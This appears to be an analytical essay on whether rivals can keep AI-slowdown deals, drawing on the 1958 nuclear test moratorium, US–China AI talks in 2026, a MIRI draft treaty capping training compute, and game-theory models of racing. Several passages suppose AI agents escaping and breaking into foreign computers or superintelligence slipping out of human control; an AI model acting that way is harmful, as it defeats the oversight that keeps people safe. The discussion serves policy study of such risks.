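In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to follow. Both countries kept testing through the summer. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin, provided the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a matching offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

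This moratorium consisted only of parallel declarations. Other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from its radioactive debris, but they could miss a small one underground. The negotiators in Geneva argued for years over on-site inspections and never agreed. The countries also had not defined exactly what counted as a test. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out a few dozen experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT, and the government did not count these as tests.

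At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, citing the French tests among its reasons, and it did so on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever.

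The Soviet Union broke the nuclear test moratorium openly, so better monitoring would not have prevented it. It gained an advantage by preparing a long series of tests while the moratorium was still in force. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962. A halt in AI training could end the same way if one side had the chips, data and code ready and the other did not. The rivals would need to limit preparations as well, or require enough notice before resuming for the less prepared side to catch up.

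Still, the three powers went almost 34 months without a declared test. In 1963 they agreed to a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where detection was hardest.

### Two announcements on one day

On 20 April 1964, after their governments had exchanged messages, President Johnson and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, separately announced that they would each produce less material for nuclear weapons. Johnson promised to cut production of plutonium by 20% and enriched uranium by 40% over four years, including cuts announced in January. Khrushchev promised to stop building two new plutonium reactors and to make substantially less uranium for weapons over the next several years. There was no treaty or inspection, and Khrushchev gave no percentage that anybody could have checked.

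The United States gave up little, since it already had more material than it needed. Johnson acknowledged this and argued that the country should not keep plants running just to provide jobs. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons altogether that year. The Soviet Union continued until the late 1980s, and outsiders could not tell whether it had made the promised cuts in the meantime. The arrangement never formally ended because neither country had accepted an obligation it could renounce.

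Like the "dead" pairs in Congress, this kind of deal is easy to make because each side may be giving up something it already planned to go without. It can improve relations at little risk, but it is weak evidence that rivals would give up something they wanted.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, agreements between the US and China on AI have been closer to the announcements of 1964 than to the treaty of 1922. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

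China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out.

The hotline could be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country escaped and broke into computers in the other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Amodei applauded the hotline, but it includes no commitment to slow down.

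Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new commitment would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

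Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to slow down if the other does. In September Trump was reluctant even to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries' new dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). China has called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

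Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that these restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How a pause looks from Shanghai

Chinese experts do not all agree about AI cooperation. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai concluded that "the prospects for China–U.S. cooperation on AI remain promising." In 2024, senior Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in proposing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

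A second Fudan University analysis, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), is much more doubtful about a pause. It accepts that any pause would need both countries, but objects that "AI training can be conducted covertly within private data centers" and that no independent body exists to check on it. It argues that the American military's agreements in May with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, worsen the problem by moving leading AI work into "classified, opaque environments". American critics usually worry about secret Chinese data centres, but Chinese inspectors would have just as much reason to ask about work on the Pentagon's networks.

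The analysis also suggests, as American critics do, that Anthropic may be promoting itself, and it cites the company's close ties to American national security. A Chinese official who shares this view might see a pause as a way to protect an American lead, just as Germany saw Churchill's naval holiday as a way to protect a British one.

It also argues that while governments negotiated a pause, "the technology itself would likely iterate through multiple generations", whereas earlier arms control dealt with weapons that changed slowly. But some agreements have come quickly. The Washington treaty took less than three months to negotiate, and the test moratorium began about ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer. A moratorium without agreed checks is quicker to arrange than a treaty but easier to abandon, as the end of the test moratorium in 1961 showed.

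The analysis adds that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers work on AI, so a pause "would be unable to cover all actors". This matters less if the deal covers only the largest training runs, which few of these groups could afford.

### A ceiling on training

*An International Agreement*, a draft published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a strict deal could look like. The institute, a non-profit in California, believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The deal would stop progress towards superintelligence until such systems could be made safe, possibly for decades, but would let people keep using existing AI.

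The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer submits its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to improve a model that predates the deal | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the maximum. The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use for a banned run.

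The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a fixed ceiling. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. Governments would ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and the United States and China could place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this monitoring less difficult than it sounds.

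The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that could act only by consensus. At first, they would be its only members. If one country suspected a secret site in the other, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The inspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

A serious flaw in this procedure is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites, because the council needs consensus. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's inspections are modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it.

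The same veto would weaken the response to a breach. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, unless the accused country sits on the council and vetoes the move. Another clause would still let any member act alone as a last resort by sabotaging another country's AI projects, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression, but China and the United States seem unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on their own territory.

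Under the draft, a country could leave with 12 months' notice, far more than the Soviet Union gave before resuming nuclear tests in 1961. Before leaving, it would have to surrender its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Nobody could peacefully force a nuclear power to do this. According to the draft's own commentary, sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

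The draft may also be out of date by its own standards. It concentrates on training because the models of 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research. It warns that governments will also have to control how people use models, which is harder to check, once models can automate a good part of that research. Claude may already be doing so at Anthropic.

### The case for keeping the lead

Many American officials would rather stay ahead of China than bargain with it. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

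Supporters of a long slowdown reply that the lead is too small to give them the time they need. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal with China alone would last longer, but the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the two countries would have to bring in others or hold them back. The short lead is also why Lifland wants a deal with China. Someone who thinks a few months of extra safety work would be enough has much less need for a deal.

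Export controls, unlike a treaty, don't depend on China's promises, so the United States can still refuse to sell chips if a deal proves impossible to check. But Chinese companies can evade the controls too, by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. November's rules therefore covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

In the long run, export controls could also make a treaty harder to check. The draft agreement relies on tracking chips from a few factories, most of them run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Bessent said China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply chain, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right, inspectors have time to set up a system while most advanced chips still come from a few suppliers. If China catches up sooner, the United States could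 lose both its leverage over chip sales and an easy way to count chips.

The remaining objection is that restraint would let the less cautious country catch up. The Soviet preparations of 1961 show that this can happen. The less cautious country could be the United States rather than China, since Trump rejected global rules and Xi asked for coordination. But a country that is behind has its own reasons to want the leader to slow down. Officials in both capitals can reasonably suspect the other side's motives, and neither side can prove its good faith just by calling for safety.

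If both governments believed that superintelligence was likely to escape control, as Roussel and colleagues assume in their model, each would have less reason to exploit the other's restraint. Neither government now acts as if it believes this.

They would also have to agree on how much each side gives up. The same ceiling on training for both would leave far more of the United States' capacity unused, because it has, by Parrack's estimate, nine times as much computing as China. By the draft's own account, its terms would give up the American lead. A ratio like 5:5:3 would preserve part of that lead, but China would probably want something in return, as Japan did in 1922. The obvious request would be access to advanced chips, which even Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting.

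## Why do these arrangements so often fail?

When no court will enforce a deal, it lasts only while each side expects to lose more from its collapse than it would gain by cheating. Party whips keep most of their pairing agreements because they will need each other again next week. The Soviet Union, by contrast, ended the nuclear test moratorium once it had a long series of tests ready.

### How much the future has to count

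Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100 every year and agree to halve their spending. Each then nets 37.5 a year instead of 25. A side that cheats nets 41.8 that year, 4.3 more than if it had kept the deal. If its rival then abandons the deal for good, the cheat nets 12.5 less in every later year than it would have under the deal.

Whether this deters cheating depends on the discount factor, which is what a unit of profit next year is worth today. At a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 next year is worth 90 now. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

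discount factor ≥ (cheat's profit − profit under the deal) ÷ (cheat's profit − profit without a deal)

For the halving deal this is 4.3 ÷ 16.8, or about 0.26, so only a very impatient rival would cheat. A deal to cut by three-quarters needs a factor of at least 0.4. If both sides stop altogether, each nets 50, but under Tullock's formula a side that then spends one cent wins the whole prize. Cheating gains that side 50 at once and loses it 25 a year afterwards, so the factor has to be at least 0.67. With three rivals it has to be at least 0.75.

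The one-cent victory is a quirk of the formula. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) adds a fixed amount to each side's effort to represent luck. If that amount is 1, a cheat facing an idle rival does best by spending 8, which wins 90% of the time, and the factor needed for a total stop falls to 0.57. A larger prize makes restraint harder in this model because luck then counts for less, and a prize of 400 raises the factor to 0.62.

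These figures apply if a betrayed rival never cooperates again. But the rival also loses 12.5 a year by refusing, so the cheat may expect forgiveness. If the halving deal resumes after one lost year, the factor needed rises from 0.26 to 0.34. One year of punishment is too little to sustain a total stop. Over two years the cheat would lose at most 50, no more than it gained, and three years would deter it only if its factor were above 0.81.

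A "year" in this example is the time the injured side takes to notice and respond. Faster inspections shorten it, so future payoffs count for more in each side's decision, even if nobody becomes more patient.

### The last round

A company that cheats escapes retaliation if the race ends before its rival can respond. Its effective discount factor, the weight it gives the next round, is therefore its ordinary discount factor multiplied by the chance of another round. In the AI race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with language models as players, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. If a company also values the next round at 0.8 of the present one, its effective factor is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That is high enough to sustain a deal to halve spending, but slightly too low to sustain a total stop.

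One unusually valuable round can also break a deal. Suppose the prize is 1,000 for a single year and then returns to 100. Cheating on the halving deal that year gains 42.9, while the punishment is still 12.5 a year, so the discount factor needed to sustain the deal rises from 0.26 to 0.77. If whoever wins that year wins for good, there are no later years in which to punish cheating, so no degree of patience can sustain the deal. Rivals who see such a year coming also have less reason to keep the deal beforehand, since they expect it to collapse.

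Many people think the race to superintelligence will end like this. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them and argues against both. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being "months behind on AGI [artificial general intelligence] could mean being permanently left behind", and that any arms control would therefore be extremely unstable. Hunter Ash argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics think, building it amounts to using it, and the loser gets no chance to retaliate.

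If both sides think the next AI model will settle the race, each has reason to cheat on the deal just before it arrives, whether or not they are right. They may be wrong, since rivals might copy or steal the winner's AI, or discover the same methods soon afterwards (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025).

### The rival that stays out

In the earlier contest between three equal rivals, each nets 11.1 without a deal. If two of them agree to cut their spending, the third can either stay out and spend whatever suits it best, or join and make the same cut.

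| Agreed cut | Each of the two nets if the third stays out | Third nets by staying out | Third nets by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 |
| 75% | 11.1 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 62.3 | 31.1 |

Two rivals that cut by more than three-quarters end up worse off than if they had made no deal. In every row, the third rival does better by staying out, but it gains only 0.2 when the cut is 10%, compared with 31 when the cut is 90%.

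The economist Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in treaties. His 1994 paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can force countries to keep such agreements, so a treaty has to be one that its members want to stay in. In both of his models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes his prediction that agreements will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and adds that climate negotiators have since confirmed this "with depressing regularity".

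Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between admitting more members and requiring more of them comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different limits, a treaty can admit a reluctant country without weakening everyone else's commitments. The Washington naval treaty did something like this when it gave Japan a lower ceiling than Britain. However, members then have to bargain over each country's limit.

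If rivals must choose between a modest deal that everyone joins and a demanding one that only some sign, the modest deal may be better. Barrett (2018) argues that this is often true of treaties between countries. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* reaches a similar conclusion even for loose agreements that don't last long.

Members can also penalize rivals that stay out or pay them to join. The treaty that protects the ozone layer did both, limiting trade with outsiders and paying poorer countries that joined. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to make more of the banned chemicals, but it signed in 1992 as its export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the change. In the three-rival contest, a penalty or payment worth about 6 would bring the third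 rival into a deal to halve spending. For a 90% cut, it would need to exceed 31, which is as much as the third rival would net inside the deal.

According to Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, when established firms in a growing market expect a newcomer, their deal may fall apart before the newcomer arrives, even if they could cooperate perfectly well afterwards. AI developers are also in a fast-growing market that many other companies would like to join.

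### Leaders and laggards

Rivals who differ in strength also differ in how much they want the deal. In the earlier example of a prize worth 300 to one side and 100 to the other, suppose both halve their spending. Either side can gain 6.4 by cheating once. The deal saves the stronger side 28.1 a year but the weaker side only 9.4, so the stronger side needs a discount factor of only 0.19 and the weaker side needs 0.41. A deal that looks fair because both sides give up the same proportion can therefore fail because the weaker side has less to lose. (The economics isn't settled: Boudreau and Shunda cite a model by J. A. Amegashie in which a larger difference between the rivals makes cooperation easier.)

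Roussel and colleagues find that a lead can make restraint harder for states racing towards superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of losing control of the system if it wins. Suppose the winner takes everything and losing control would be 2.5 times as bad as winning would be good. Under their formulas, two equally matched states could settle into either a joint pause or a race. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when neither races, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. At 88%, the leader prefers to pause even though the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

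The middle case would change if losing were less terrible. If the loser kept 30% of what the winner gets, the laggard would pause as long as the leader did. People also seem to take more risks when they are behind, judging by the title of a 2026 experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

Rivals may not know who is ahead, and researchers who have modelled the race disagree about whether they should. In *Racing to the precipice*, an early model published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they have information about one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, Fudenberg and Koh conclude from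 their model of hidden progress that firms should reveal what they are doing internally.

The difference is probably in what the rivals can do with the information. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can only cut more corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and each is discouraged from speeding up because its rival can do the same in response. This suggests that publishing a ranking of AI companies might do harm if they have no agreement, while showing the same figures to parties to a deal would help.

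### Prisoner's dilemma or game of trust?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios described the race between companies. In the model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and every state does as little safety work as it can. This follows directly from the assumption that states care only about relative capability, which leaves disaster out of the formula for security.

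The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a state that knows its rival has stopped. If the state builds superintelligence anyway, it either keeps control and wins, or loses control and everyone suffers. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is a bad bet once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the same argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and call the game a trust dilemma.

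The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. Ash's argument that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster was well above 50% is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. In the experiment on falling behind, thresholds are closer to Ash's because a company can lose only its own winnings. If players must choose at the start to be always safe or always reckless, mutual safety is stable only when recklessness carries at least a 51.5% risk of losing everything, while mutual recklessness remains stable up to a 92% risk.

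Some people would put a much higher value on winning than the post does. One commenter points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might risk his own life to get it sooner.

Cooperating in a stag hunt is still hard when rivals don't trust each other. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, disaster is nine times as bad as losing, and the two sides have equal chances of winning if both build. If the chance of losing control is 12%, a state should build when it thinks there is more than a 19% chance that its rival is secretly building. If the chance of losing control is 20%, that threshold rises to 56%. A greater shared danger therefore makes it reasonable to hold back despite somewhat more mistrust.

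The two sides also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one side thinks building carries a 20% chance of disaster and the other thinks 5%. The worried side would stop if its rival did, but the rival would build anyway. Expecting this, the worried side builds too, though both would have preferred that neither build. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described how cautious AI companies have less reason to expect restraint in return when less cautious ones underestimate the risk.

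### When fear of disaster doesn't help

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals may not slow down even when both recognise the danger. Suppose whoever deploys first has a 90% chance of winning 100 and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 1,000. The first side expects to lose 10 and the second expects to lose 100. Going first is better by 90 however bad the disaster is, because it hits both sides whoever causes it. So both sides rush to deploy first, even though each expects a loss from doing so.

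This reasoning holds only if the rival is certain to go ahead. If it would wait as long as the other side waited, the choice would be between losing 10 and losing nothing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says their result differs from his because they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. Both results can be right, because fear of disaster might keep rivals from starting a race but fail to stop one in which each is sure the other will carry on.

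Tan proposes making developers pay for the harm they cause or making the winner share the prize. In the example above, if the winner had to give away half its winnings, neither side would gain by going first. He thinks verifying research would slow the race for most of its length, but that a deal would become unstable near the end, when one last sprint could win the race, which is the last-round problem again.

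The number of competitors matters too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. But in the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

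Fudenberg and Koh's recent *Cooperating against Catastrophe* explains why one race can look like a prisoner's dilemma to some people and a game of trust to others. In its model, disaster can strike only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing at full speed for ever is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing can be equilibria, and this middle range is wider the more each firm's progress hurts the other. In one example from this range, a leader facing a rival determined to race would earn only 1.5% less by slowing down, but that is enough to keep it racing.

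In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a rival that would never stop, however dangerous the race became. In one very dangerous example, their formulas imply that two sane firms will race to disaster if each thinks there is less than a 9% chance that the other is sane. Between 9% and about 17%, they might stop together or race. Above that, the more they trust each other, the less likely they are to race for ever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

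Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that he, like Hassabis, would prefer a pause that everyone joined, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Players in a stag hunt would also prefer that everyone stop, and they would need only evidence that the others had stopped. So either Amodei doubts that such evidence is possible, or he thinks at least one company would keep going even after seeing it.

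### The cases compared

Of the deals below that rivals had to police themselves, the ones that held for years were between parties who could see most breaches and expected to keep dealing with each other. The cases differ in too many ways to show which cause matters most. AI developers are in an unusually hard position because they can't yet check each other well and many of them expect the race to have a final round.

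| Case | Could each side check? | Did they expect to deal again? | Outsiders | Stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the House of Commons | Yes, from published votes | Yes, every week | Few | Usually one routine vote | Mostly held, with some famous breaches |
| Vote swaps | No | Rarely | Did little harm | One vote each | Some people kept their word, but nobody knows how many |
| People's Pledge, 2012 | Mostly, because the ads were public | Not necessarily | Outside groups, deterred by the penalty | A Senate seat | Held, but the candidates bought more ads themselves |
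| Cigarette ads on television | Yes | Yes | New brands, which the ban kept off the air | Market share | A law ended the ads, and spending later recovered |
| Agreements not to recruit staff | Usually, because staff reported calls | Yes | Facebook and Palm refused to join | Wages and key engineers | Held until the government sued |
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Numbers of ships, but not always their weight | Yes | Few | National security | Battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936, but the race moved to cruisers |
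| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Large tests only | Yes | France | National security | Lasted almost 34 months |
| AI developers, 2026 | Only in part | Perhaps not after superintelligence | Newcomers and Chinese companies | Possibly control of the future | Separate slowdowns, but no matched deal |
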